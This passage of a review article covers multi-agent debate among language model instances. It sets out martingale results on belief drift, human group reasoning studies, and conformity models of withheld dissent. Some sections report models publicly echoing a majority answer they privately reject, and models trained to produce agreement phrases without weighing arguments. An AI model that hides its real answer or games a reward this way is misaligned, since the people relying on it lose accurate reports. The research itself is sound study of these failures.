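Accuracy stayed close to flat on four of the tests, but on formal logic it fell by nine points between the first round and the fifth. On arithmetic, the largest change happened in the first round, which the plot leaves out. The theorem predicts no expected change in that round either. In its first round, Llama's accuracy fell by about ten points on arithmetic and eight on GSM8K, and rose by four on CommonsenseQA and six on HH-RLHF.

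Some of the decline may come from answers that were cut off or that the scoring program could not read. The experiments limited each response to 512 tokens, and an instance that discusses other instances' solutions as well as its own may run out of space. On arithmetic, the group's vote after two rounds was right 76.0% of the time, although the average instance was right only 48.8% of the time. This could happen if many responses contained no usable answer. Ferreira and colleagues found a related fault in their own experiments, where discussion transcripts had grown longer than the software allowed the model to read, without any warning. Correcting this moved discussion from 1.8 points behind voting to a tie.

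Even a perfectly flat average would not prove that beliefs follow a martingale. Suppose that in one round accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.9 on half the questions and falls from 0.4 to 0.3 on the rest. The average stays at 0.6, but anyone who knew the current accuracy on a question could predict which way it would move, which would be impossible in a martingale. Choi and colleagues also ran the next round five times from the same point on formal logic and compared the average result with the accuracy before it. The two differed by no more than 2.3 points in all six comparisons, but this check has the same weakness because it averages over all the questions.

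In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether the belief expressed at one step of a debate predicts the next change in belief. They had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question and used a separate model to rate the belief expressed at each step. They did this for six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, with three prompts each. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 combinations showed a statistically significant relation. On decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper, 11 of the 18 showed one, and in all 11 a higher belief predicted a larger upward change. So the martingale property seems to depend on the task. This evidence is indirect, though, because the copies had to defend assigned positions, whereas instances in a peer discussion can agree at any point.

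### Counting answers and ignoring reasons

The theorem is certain given its premises, so its relevance depends on how closely real instances satisfy them. The first premise is that an instance only counts answers. In the Dirichlet model, a complete derivation and a bare guess have the same effect if they end in the same answer. If real instances recognise sound reasoning when they read it, correct answers will sway them more than an equal number of wrong ones, and belief in the correct answer will rise on average. If they find confident mistakes more persuasive, that belief will fall on average. Because the theorem assumes that neither effect occurs, it cannot be used as evidence against them.

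Real instances seem to do more than average one another's views. Many models of opinion replace each person's opinion with a weighted average of opinions in the group, so nobody can end up outside the group's initial range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of language models do leave that range. Several 2026 designs also add elements that the counting rule lacks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique of the discussion, Zhu and colleagues add stated confidence, and *Breaking the Martingale Curse* adds predictions about peers. All three claim a drift towards the correct answer.

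Individual accuracy can change even if instances ignore arguments. In the Dirichlet model, an instance with weights of 6 and 4 gives the second answer 40% of the time. If every instance instead adopted the majority's answer, individual accuracy would rise to that of the vote, from 0.6 to 0.683 in the example. The martingale therefore depends on instances responding in proportion to the count as well as ignoring arguments.

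The counting rule also needs a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem does not apply to creative writing, which has no such list and whose quality people judge on a continuous scale. Discussion might therefore help with creative writing, but the theorem's not applying is no evidence that it does. Choi and colleagues suggest that counting groups of responses with similar meanings could extend the rule to open-ended tasks. When they tested discussion on summarising 30 news articles, the overlap in wording between the summaries and reference summaries changed little over three rounds.

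### Treating copies as fresh evidence

The rule for adding counts also assumes that each visible answer is new evidence. In the example, an instance's total weight doubles from 5 to 10 in one round, as if it had learned as much from its peers as it knew before. But the peers are copies of the same model, and the instance could have produced their answers by sampling again. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) notes that in most experiments on discussion, every instance sees the same question and evidence, so discussion mainly reweights or revises answers that were already available.

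Rational updating alone does not make discussion neutral. As He and colleagues explain, a rational Bayesian reasoner's beliefs form a martingale only from the reasoner's own point of view, without knowing which answer is correct. Suppose a reasoner gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, then receives a hint that points to the correct answer 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its belief in A becomes 0.857 if the hint points to A and 0.273 if it points to B. The reasoner expects these outcomes with probabilities 0.56 and 0.44, so its average belief in A after the hint is still 0.6. But if A is correct, the hint points to A with probability 0.8, and the expected belief in A is 0.74.

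Useful evidence therefore raises the expected belief in the correct answer, even though the reasoner cannot predict which way its own belief will move. In the theorem of Choi and colleagues, this expected belief does not rise, because the peers' answers come from the same distribution as the instance's own and carry no further information about which answer is correct. This would not hold for a peer that had read a different document or checked a calculation with a tool.

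### When instances hold different beliefs

The proof also assumes that each instance's belief equals the average belief of the instances whose answers it sees, itself included. This is true when identical instances all read one another, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. It is also true when each instance sees only its own earlier answers, and when instances are split into separate groups and the condition holds within each group.

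The martingale property can fail when instances read only some of their peers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three instances in a line, where the middle one reads both others and each end one reads only the middle. All start with weights of 1 and 1. If only the first answers correctly, their beliefs after one round are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The average of these is 0.383, slightly below the middle instance's own belief, so its expected next belief falls to 0.394. The expected beliefs of the end instances are 0.483 and 0.275. The three beliefs move towards one another, but their average barely changes, from 0.383 to 0.384. This fits Choi and colleagues' conjecture that short discussions of this kind stay close to a martingale.

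For instances that start with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues prove a weaker result about the group as a whole. They define the collective belief as the fraction of the instances' combined weight that is on the correct answer. It is a martingale if all instances have the same total weight and each reads all the others. For example, two instances with weights of (4, 1) and (2, 3) have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 in the correct answer. After one round, their expected beliefs are 0.743 and 0.457. The better instance has become worse and the weaker one better, but the average is still 0.6.

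Requiring equal total weights is a strong assumption, because an instance with more weight changes its belief less. If the better instance starts with (8, 2) instead of (4, 1), its belief is still 0.8, but its peer's answers move it less, and the average of the two beliefs rises from 0.6 to an expected 0.612. If the weaker instance has more weight, with (4, 6) against (4, 1), the expected average falls to 0.588. So even when instances only count answers, discussion among instances with different weights can raise or lower their average accuracy, depending on whether the more accurate ones have more weight.

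## The case for discussion: recognising a correct argument

The martingale theorem assumes that an instance gives a complete derivation no more weight than a bare guess. Supporters of discussion reject this assumption, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. If one member of a group finds such an answer, the others can check and adopt it, even if their own initial answers were different and a vote would have discarded it.

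### When truth wins in human groups

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied how many correct members a group needs in order to agree on the correct answer. He had people solve problems alone and then in groups, and looked for the rule that best predicted a group's answer from its members' answers. The choice of rule makes a large difference. For a group of five whose members are each right with probability 0.3, the main candidates give these results:

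| Rule | Correct members needed | Probability that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 0.832 |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | 0.472 |
| Majority | 3 | 0.163 |

In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, Laughlin and Ellis (1986) found that groups working on mathematical problems followed the truth-wins rule. In Laughlin's studies of vocabulary and verbal analogies, a correct member usually needed the support of a second one. On matters of judgement, groups tended to follow the majority. Laughlin and Ellis attribute the difference to how well a member can demonstrate the answer. For an answer to be demonstrable, the group must share a system of ideas, such as algebra, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it needs the ability,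 time and motivation to show them.

The best-known example uses a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick only the cards one must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people pick E alone, or E and 4. The correct choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Few people think of the 7, but the explanation is easy to follow.

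Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave a version of this task to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six. At a success rate of 9%, a majority of five independent students would be right less than 1% of the time. If a group succeeded whenever it contained someone who would have solved the puzzle alone ("truth wins"), about 40% of groups would succeed. Some groups may therefore have worked out an answer that no member would have found alone. But the 9% represents three students, and if the true rate were 20%, about 70% of the groups would have contained a solver.

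A group might also adopt a correct answer because the person who holds it sounds sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this explanation in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Participants must say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly reply that it depends on whether Linda is married.

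In two experiments, people answered alone and then read an argument for a different answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong switched to the correct answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. The most confident participants changed their minds as often as the least confident. In two further experiments, one of them with ten-year-olds, participants solved problems alone, then in groups, then alone again. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when another member was more confident. Many participants could then solve new problems of the same kind, which would be hard to explain if they had merely deferred to someone.

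Copies of one model should easily meet some of Laughlin's conditions. An instance that failed on a problem has the same knowledge as the one that solved it, so it should be able to follow the solution. Experiments are needed to show whether it will pick that solution out from several wrong ones.

### What a discussion gains and loses

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the difference between a discussion's accuracy and the first vote's into three parts:

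gain over the vote = H · R + N · I − V · L

H is the recoverable headroom, the share of questions on which at least one instance is right but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that the instances answer correctly after discussion. N is the share of questions on which no instance starts with the correct answer, and I is the fraction of these that they answer correctly after discussion. V is the accuracy of the first vote, and L is the fraction of its correct answers that are wrong after discussion.

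Take an invented test of 1,000 questions:

| Situation before discussion | Questions | Effect of discussion | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote wrong, somebody right | 120 | recovers 45% | +54 |
| Nobody right | 180 | solves 5% | +9 |
| Vote right | 700 | loses 4% | −28 |

The discussion answers 35 more questions correctly than the vote, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. If it lost 9% of the vote's correct answers instead of 4%, it would lose 63 correct answers and fix 63 wrong ones, for no net gain. Because the vote is usually right, losing a small share of its correct answers can cancel the gain from fixing a large share of its wrong ones.

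The formula is an identity, so it holds for any procedure that replaces the first vote, including a coin toss. It becomes informative when researchers measure its terms, as Zhao and colleagues did for teams of four copies of a model. They made hundreds of copies by adding small random changes to the model's weights, then selected teams likely to cover different questions. One selection method used an answer key, and the other used only agreement among the copies. They selected the teams using problems from a mathematics contest and tested them on 300 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The results below are converted from percentages to numbers of questions.

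| Model and selection method | First vote right | Headroom | Recovered | Newly found | Lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, agreement | 217 | 35 | 16 | 2 | 6 | +12 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer key | 226 | 25 | 12 | 1 | 9 | +4 |
| OLMo3-7B, agreement | 166 | 44 | 16 | 2 | 9 | +9 |
| OLMo3-7B, answer key | 162 | 46 | 12 | 1 | 6 | +7 |

Nearly all the gains from discussion came from cases where a minority already had the correct answer. The group adopted that answer in between a quarter and a half of these cases, and rarely found a correct answer that nobody had proposed.

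A group that starts with a correct answer more often does not necessarily score better, because it still has to recognise that answer. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen2.5-7B and started the discussion with five chosen to be as different as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five from 79% to 91%. But discussion never beat a plain vote by more than four points on any of their tests, and it scored two points lower on the full MMLU exam.

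### Conditions for a positive drift

Zhao and colleagues also add checking to the Dirichlet model behind the martingale theorem. Each answer still adds weight by being counted, but the reader then adds extra weight to whichever answers seem well supported. This raises belief in the correct answer above the level that counting alone would give if and only if

extra weight on the correct answer / total extra weight > belief in the correct answer after counting

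Suppose counting gives the correct answer a weight of 4 and a wrong one a weight of 6. The belief in the correct answer is 0.4, so checking helps if more than 40% of the extra weight goes to that answer. If checking adds 3 to the correct answer and 2 to the wrong one, the belief rises to 0.467, but the wrong answer still leads by 8 to 7. Adding 4 and 1 instead would put the correct answer ahead by 8 to 7. An instance can therefore check arguments with some skill and still leave most wrong majorities in place.

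*Learning from Self-Debate* contains the same condition and a formula for the size of the drift. Let S be an instance's total weight before a round and C the weight that the round adds. Let δ be the checking weight that the correct answer receives beyond its proportional share, which is the total checking weight times the current belief. If counting is neutral, the expected change in belief is

drift = δ / (S + C)

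With S = 10, C = 10 and δ = 1, belief rises by 0.05 in the first round. Because S grows by 10 every round, the same δ adds only 0.033 in the second round and 0.025 in the third. If the model is right, most of the benefit should come early.

Training can increase δ. The researchers had a model solve a problem several times, showed it two of its own solutions, and rewarded it for a correct final answer. The more successful version used solutions that ended in the model's two most common answers. They tested Qwen3-8B on four sets of mathematical problems with five instances and one round of discussion. Discussion scored 0.6 points below the first vote after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.9 points above it after the new training (61.6% against 56.7%). But the new training also improved the model's independent answers, and separate votes by the same trained model averaged 65.0%. The votes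 and the discussion did not use equal compute, because these votes used 32 answers per problem on three of the sets and four on the other, while the discussion used ten.

Confidence is another possible source of drift. In the version of the Dirichlet model that Zhu and colleagues use, each answer adds its stated confidence, rather than 1, to the weights. They assume that confidence is higher on average for correct answers, and derive from this that belief in the correct answer drifts upward. For five instances with weights of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, and a confidence of 0.8 for correct answers and 0.4 for wrong ones, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.655 after one round. It would fall if wrong answers came with the higher confidence.

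Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained models to report their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence that other models reported. They compared this with training models only to combine answers, using the same diverse starting answers. The models trained to use confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, over eight test sets and two models, though by less than a point in six of them. During training, the models stopped engaging with the other responses and gave only a final answer. The researchers then added a reward for expressions such as "I agree" and "convinced", which a model can produce without weighing anyone's argument.

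Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, take a different approach. They suppose that every response comes from some underlying interpretation of the question, which they call a latent concept. An instance reads the other responses, applies Bayes' rule to decide which interpretation is most likely, and answers accordingly. Their theorem that discussion beats the first vote rests on these assumptions:

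- The correct interpretation leads to the right answer more often than any other does.
- The question itself is more probable under the correct interpretation.
- No instance rules out any interpretation in advance.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, responses are independent of one another and of the earlier discussion.
- At least one first response fits the correct interpretation better than any other.

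In this model, one good derivation can outweigh several bad ones. Suppose an instance starts with even odds between a correct interpretation and a wrong one. It reads two wrong responses, each twice as probable under the wrong interpretation as under the correct one, and one correct response that is ten times as probable under the correct interpretation. The odds become 10 to 4 in favour of the correct interpretation, a probability of 0.71, although a majority vote among the three responses would have chosen the wrong one.

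But if the correct response is only three times as probable under the correct interpretation, the odds are 3 to 4 and the probability falls to 0.43. Three uninformative responses would have left it at 0.5. This contradicts a supporting theorem of Hu and colleagues, which states that any set of responses containing one that fits the correct interpretation best leads to higher expected accuracy than any set without one. Accuracy also depends on how strongly that response favours the correct interpretation. The independence assumption is also doubtful after the first round, and they acknowledge that it may fail if instances copy one another.

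This theorem and the martingale result differ because an instance in the Dirichlet model sees only which answer a response gives, while an instance in the model of Hu and colleagues also judges how well the response fits the question. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* reconciles the two results by distinguishing a neutral regime, in which instances are symmetric, from a corrective one, in which at least one instance has a correct response. That distinction does not fully explain the difference, because groups in the Dirichlet model usually contain a correct answer too, and their expected belief still does not change.

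### Tests on two small models

Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary discussion among four instances of Qwen3-4B or OLMo3-7B, two small open models. The prompt told each instance to check its previous answer against those of its peers. They compared the majority answer after three rounds with a vote over 20 independent answers, which they treat as using the same amount of computation. Discussion averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions with Qwen, compared with 71.6% for the vote. With OLMo, discussion averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%.

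Most of discussion's lead over the vote with Qwen comes from 60 questions about moral scenarios, on which discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, discussion averages 78.3% and the vote 77.5%. Discussion's score on those questions is also unstable, averaging 67.7% in five later runs of ordinary discussion with the same sampling settings. With OLMo, discussion's lead does not depend on those questions, but it beat the vote on only four of the eight sets. It won by ten points, or six questions, in accounting and lost by three points on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

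These discussions ended with a vote, and a judge (a further model call) broke any ties. To see whether the judge alone explained the gains, the researchers applied the same procedure to the answers given before discussion. Averaged over four kinds of Qwen3-4B team and five tests, it raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%. With the same procedure, accuracy was 78.3% after two rounds of discussion and 78.5% after three. For teams with identical weights, five rounds added 1.85 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 3.18).

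So breaking ties does not explain the improvement, but a second try still might, because the experiment has no control in which models reconsider without input from peers. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gained as much from reconsidering alone as from reading its peers' reasoning. The improvement also depends on the model, since the older Qwen2.5-3B did not improve under the same procedure.

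To test recognition more directly, Zhao and colleagues took saved discussions in which the first answers included both correct and wrong ones. They kept the question, the candidate answers and one instance's first response fixed, and changed only the peer messages that instance read. Instances gave the correct answer 32.5% of the time after reading neutral messages, and 65.5% of the time after reading three short messages supporting the correct answer.

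This apparently large effect could come from instances simply following their peers, because all three messages favoured the right answer. When the messages did not state the answer they supported, accuracy stayed close to the neutral level. Most of the increase came from OLMo, whose accuracy rose from 30% to 86% on one test and to 88% on the other. Qwen's accuracy rose from 32% to 46% and from 38% to 42%.

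A better experiment used real reasoning, some correct and some wrong, matched for length and with every stated answer removed. Both models gave the correct answer higher odds after reading correct reasoning than after reading wrong reasoning. The smallest average gap, for OLMo on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, corresponds to odds about seven times higher. But a model that accepts whatever it reads could also show this gap, since correct reasoning would move it towards the correct answer and wrong reasoning would move it away. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked whether correct reasoning helped more than wrong reasoning hurt, relative to a neutral text, and found that it did for both models on both tests. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the models recognise correct reasoning, although the instances were mostly wrong after the neutral text and so had more room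 to move towards the correct answer than away from it.

OLMo's teams had headroom on MATH500 but still scored lower after discussion. In all four kinds of team, the first vote was wrong but at least one member had the correct answer on 3.3% to 6.3% of questions. Discussion nevertheless ended 0.3 to 1.7 points below the first vote, because the teams lost more correct majorities than they gained correct answers elsewhere. Across Qwen's tests, larger headroom went with larger gains (correlation 0.77). However, both quantities subtract the first vote's score, so a first vote that is low by chance raises both and makes the relation look stronger than it is.

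### Would a separate checker do as well?

If an instance can recognise a correct argument during a discussion, it should also be able to do so as a separate checker that reads the first answers and picks one. A perfect checker would recover all the headroom without losing any correct answers. In Zhao and colleagues' ordinary discussions with Qwen3-4B on five tests, it would have raised average accuracy from 75.7% to 83.0%, while discussion raised it to 77.9%. Such a checker cannot find an answer that no instance proposed, but the teams in the table above rarely found one either.

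In practice, a checker can be less accurate than the majority vote. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied when to overturn the majority at the end of a discussion. Shu's *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a language model that read the whole discussion was right in only 42.7% of the cases where it overturned the majority, and that it lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 points. A classifier trained to intervene cautiously was right in 81.2% of such cases. The difference suggests that a checker must be able to recognise when to keep the majority's answer.

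For some tasks, answers can be checked against evidence that doesn't come from a language model. In Shu's own experiment, seven models from different companies judged whether computer programs were correct. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and let the outcome replace one model's vote. Replacing each of the seven votes in turn for all 291 programs gave 2,037 substitutions. Before discussion, the substitutions corrected eight decisions and made none wrong. After one, two or three rounds of discussion, they changed no decisions.

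Replacing a single vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three, and the first round of discussion reduced the number of these splits from ten to two. Shu concludes that checking should come before discussion. The voting rule also limited what the check could do. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, however many models approve of it, so a rule that let a failed test override the panel could also have corrected unanimous mistakes.

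The first round of an ordinary discussion is close to a vote among checkers, since each instance reads all the proposed solutions before answering. In Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, that round brought nearly all of the benefit. The majority's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% after one round and never exceeded 78.4% in the next four. A direct comparison would have instances that had not answered the question read the first solutions and vote. If they did as well as discussion did, a group could get the benefit of recognising correct arguments without any further exchange. Zhao and colleagues' control does not test this, because its judge decided only ties, which made up 8.8% of the questions before discussion.

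## The case against discussion: conformity and lost independence

An instance that can recognise a correct argument may still accept a wrong one, especially when several peers repeat it. Critics argue that this happens often enough to cancel the benefit of discussion, and that a group that talks until it agrees looks more reliable than it is.

### How a repeated error gains weight

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, use the kind of model that Hu and colleagues adopted a year later, in which an instance infers an interpretation of the question and answers accordingly. After reading its peers, the instance gives each interpretation this weight:

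weight without peers × P(response 1) × P(response 2) × … × P(response n)

Each P is the probability of that peer's response under the interpretation. An answer that fits the peers' responses therefore becomes more probable, and each further response of the same kind multiplies the effect. Suppose an instance starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the correct interpretation, and each peer response containing a common error is twice as probable under the wrong interpretation.

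| Responses with the error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct interpretation | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Like the counting rule in the Dirichlet model, this formula treats every response as new evidence, even when it comes from a copy of the same model. Estornell and Liu prove that as similar responses accumulate, the next answer comes to depend only on the interpretation behind them, not on the other responses or even the question. They also prove that accuracy after the last round falls as more members share a misconception. They note that adding other models may not help, because different models share much of their training data.

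In one experiment, models saw eleven responses and repeated a chosen answer more often when more of the responses gave it. But following the majority cannot by itself make a group do worse than its first vote, since the vote would have returned the same mistake. Discussion does worse only if some groups lose a correct majority, which the formula allows. Suppose three correct responses are each twice as probable under the correct interpretation as under the wrong one, and two wrong responses are each four times as probable under the wrong one. Even odds then become 8 to 16, and the wrong minority prevails.

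Estornell and Liu's results do not show whether this happens often. With six copies of a model and ten rounds, they found that discussion beat a single answer in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, but they did not compare it with a vote. They also tried to weaken the echo by selecting only responses that were relevant to the question and differed from one another, then having a model correct the errors it found before passing them on. With six copies of GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy on MMLU from 74% with ordinary discussion to 79%, but required extra model calls.

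### Correct answers abandoned

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the vote after discussion with the first vote. They ran ten groups of three instances for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three tests, and repeated this five times. Some groups used a single model and others mixed models. The vote after discussion was less accurate than the first vote in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. The single-model groups scored as follows.

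| Three copies of | Test | One instance | First vote | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 41.6% | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 34.0% | 33.6% | 24.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 34.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 57.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 55.6% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 76.4% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
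| GPT-4o-mini | CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 82.6% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three, barely changed. For Llama, voting added six points on each multiple-choice test, and discussion then removed about four of them. Random copying could explain this loss, because a group whose members copy one another at random until they agree is only as accurate as one member. Mistral's result on MMLU needs another explanation, because its groups ended almost ten points below a single instance, at about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Perhaps its instances switched to wrong answers more readily than to correct ones, or many of its later responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

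Wynn and colleagues report that models frequently switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them. The prompt told each instance to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", which may have encouraged this. The experiment also had no control condition without peers, so it is unclear how many of the switches would have happened anyway.

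### When losses outweigh corrections

Whether abandoned answers lower accuracy depends on how many wrong answers the discussion corrects in return. Let u be the probability that a wrong instance becomes correct in a round, v the probability that a correct one becomes wrong, and p the individual accuracy before the round. The expected change in accuracy is

(1 − p) · u − p · v

This is negative when p is above u / (u + v). *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if u and v stay constant and add up to no more than 1, accuracy moves towards this threshold from either side, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − u − v.

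With u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, for example, the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts with an individual accuracy of 0.60 rises to 0.66 and then 0.70, while one that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.81 and then 0.79. Instances in the second group are three times as likely to correct a mistake as to abandon a correct answer, but the group starts with more than five times as many correct answers as mistakes. At an accuracy of 0.95, instances would have to be at least 19 times as likely to correct a mistake as to abandon a correct answer for accuracy not to fall.

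Discussion can harm weak models more than strong ones, because the rates at which correct instances become wrong and wrong instances become correct differ between models and tests. Among the single-model groups of Wynn and colleagues, those of the weakest model lost the most accuracy on both multiple-choice tests. Mistral's individual accuracy on MMLU probably fell from a starting point of 34%. For accuracy to fall from that level, a correct instance must be at least about twice as likely to become wrong as a wrong one is to become correct.

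Constant rates are a strong assumption. If instances copied randomly chosen peers, for example, both rates would depend on how common each answer was. The expected gains and losses would then cancel at every level of accuracy, as in the martingale theorem.

### A critical level of withheld dissent

Both rates may also depend on whether instances that disagree with the majority say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. Each instance has a private answer, makes a public statement, and sees only the others' statements. If its private answer differs from the visible majority, it states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalisation rate.

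An instance that states its own answer reconsiders with probability ρ times the share of visible statements that give a different answer. When it reconsiders, it chooses the correct answer with probability r.

Whether a group can recover from a wrong majority depends on what happens to a few correct members when nearly everyone else is wrong. In each round, a correct member faces three possibilities:

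- It withholds its answer and then gives it up, with probability c · a.
- It states its answer, reconsiders because everyone disagrees, and ends up wrong, with probability (1 − c) · ρ · (1 − r).
- It states its answer and converts others. If q instances see the statement, and each sees q statements in all, each reconsiders with probability ρ/q and becomes correct with probability r. The expected number of converts is therefore (1 − c) · ρ · r.

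Combining the losses with the converts, each correct member leads on average to

1 − c · a + (1 − c) · g

correct members, where g = ρ · r − ρ · (1 − r) is the net correction rate. The minority grows if this number is above 1, which requires (1 − c) · g to exceed c · a. Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = g / (g + a)

With a = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the threshold c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If instances withhold dissent 30% of the time, each correct member leads to 1.27 correct members and the minority grows. At 70%, each leads to 0.83 and the minority dies out. Converts appear a round later than the statements that persuaded them, which affects how fast the minority grows or shrinks but not the threshold.

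Withholding does little lasting damage in this model unless instances also internalise what they say, since c* approaches 1 as a approaches zero. If reconsidering is no better than chance, g is zero or negative and a wrong majority persists even when everyone speaks openly. If g is positive, a group that already agrees on the correct answer keeps it at any level of withholding, because nobody sees any dissent. Conformity then does harm by stopping groups from recovering from a wrong majority, and that recovery is supposed to be discussion's main advantage over a vote.

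*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) also predicts a tipping point. In its model, a group moves to a shared bias once conformity passes a critical level, which depends on the language models' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

### Measuring the rates in nine models

Mansuri and colleagues estimated c, a and g for nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their main task was a hidden profile in which five instances, each holding some of the facts, chose the better of two job candidates. In each of three rounds, an instance published a recommendation and could disclose one of its facts. In a separate call with the same information, the researchers asked the instance for its own answer and promised that nobody on the panel would see it.

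The researchers then examined every case in which an instance's previous private answer differed from the visible majority. The withholding rate is the share of these cases in which the instance publicly stated the majority's answer. The internalisation rate is the share of those statements that the instance's new private answer matched. Net correction is the rate at which instances facing dissent moved from wrong to correct, minus the rate at which they moved from correct to wrong.

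These definitions cannot distinguish conformity from persuasion. An instance that sensibly changed its mind after reading a new fact still counts as having withheld its old answer and internalised the new one. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the private answers as measurements rather than evidence of what a model believes.

Instructions changed the withholding rate as expected. It was lowest when instances were told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, and highest when they were told that the team valued cohesion. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain over the first vote shrank as withholding rose further above the critical rate. The same relation appeared on two other sets of problems but was unclear on a third, MuSiQue, which requires facts from several documents. Net correction there was always negative, so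 the predicted recovery was zero, yet discussion still produced a small gain.

The researchers tested whether withholding private answers causes the loss by replacing the public statements of four models. When the software made every instance state the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When it published every instance's private answer instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so withholding did not cause their loss.

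For these newer models, the more likely problem is that they also adopt the majority's answer privately. Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others but stayed above their own critical rates under every instruction, because they internalised so much. When the researchers switched reasoning off in five models and set it to its lowest level in a sixth, withholding did not change consistently. Internalisation fell or stayed about the same, while net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six. Both changes raise the critical rate. For example, if a fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and g rose from 0.2 to 0.4, c* would rise from 0.18 to 0.44.

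The task may explain part of this result. Its shared briefing is designed to favour the weaker candidate, so an instance that reasons carefully from the visible evidence will often side with a wrong majority. In most of the cases where reasoning models were counted as withholding, the visible evidence did support the majority. The instances also exchanged only recommendations and single facts, not free-form arguments. On an ordinary question, where the shared information isn't designed to mislead, switching reasoning off could easily make both the first answers and the discussion worse.

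In simulated discussions using the estimated rates, the model predicted outcomes well for groups that started with a correct majority but underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong one. Those recoveries happened when private facts reached the rest of the group, and the model leaves out this sharing of information.

### What agreement is worth after a discussion

Discussion can make agreement less informative without changing accuracy. Suppose three instances independently answer a two-option question, each with a 0.7 probability of being correct. They can vote without discussion, talk until everyone adopts the initial majority's answer, or copy one another at random until they agree.

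| Procedure | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 0.343 | 0.027 | 93% |
| All adopt the majority's answer | 0.784 | 0.216 | 78% |
| Random copying until all agree | 0.700 | 0.300 | 70% |

In the second row, the group is exactly as accurate as a majority vote, but it is always unanimous, so unanimity no longer identifies the questions on which all three instances agreed independently. After random copying, three matching answers are no stronger evidence than a single answer.

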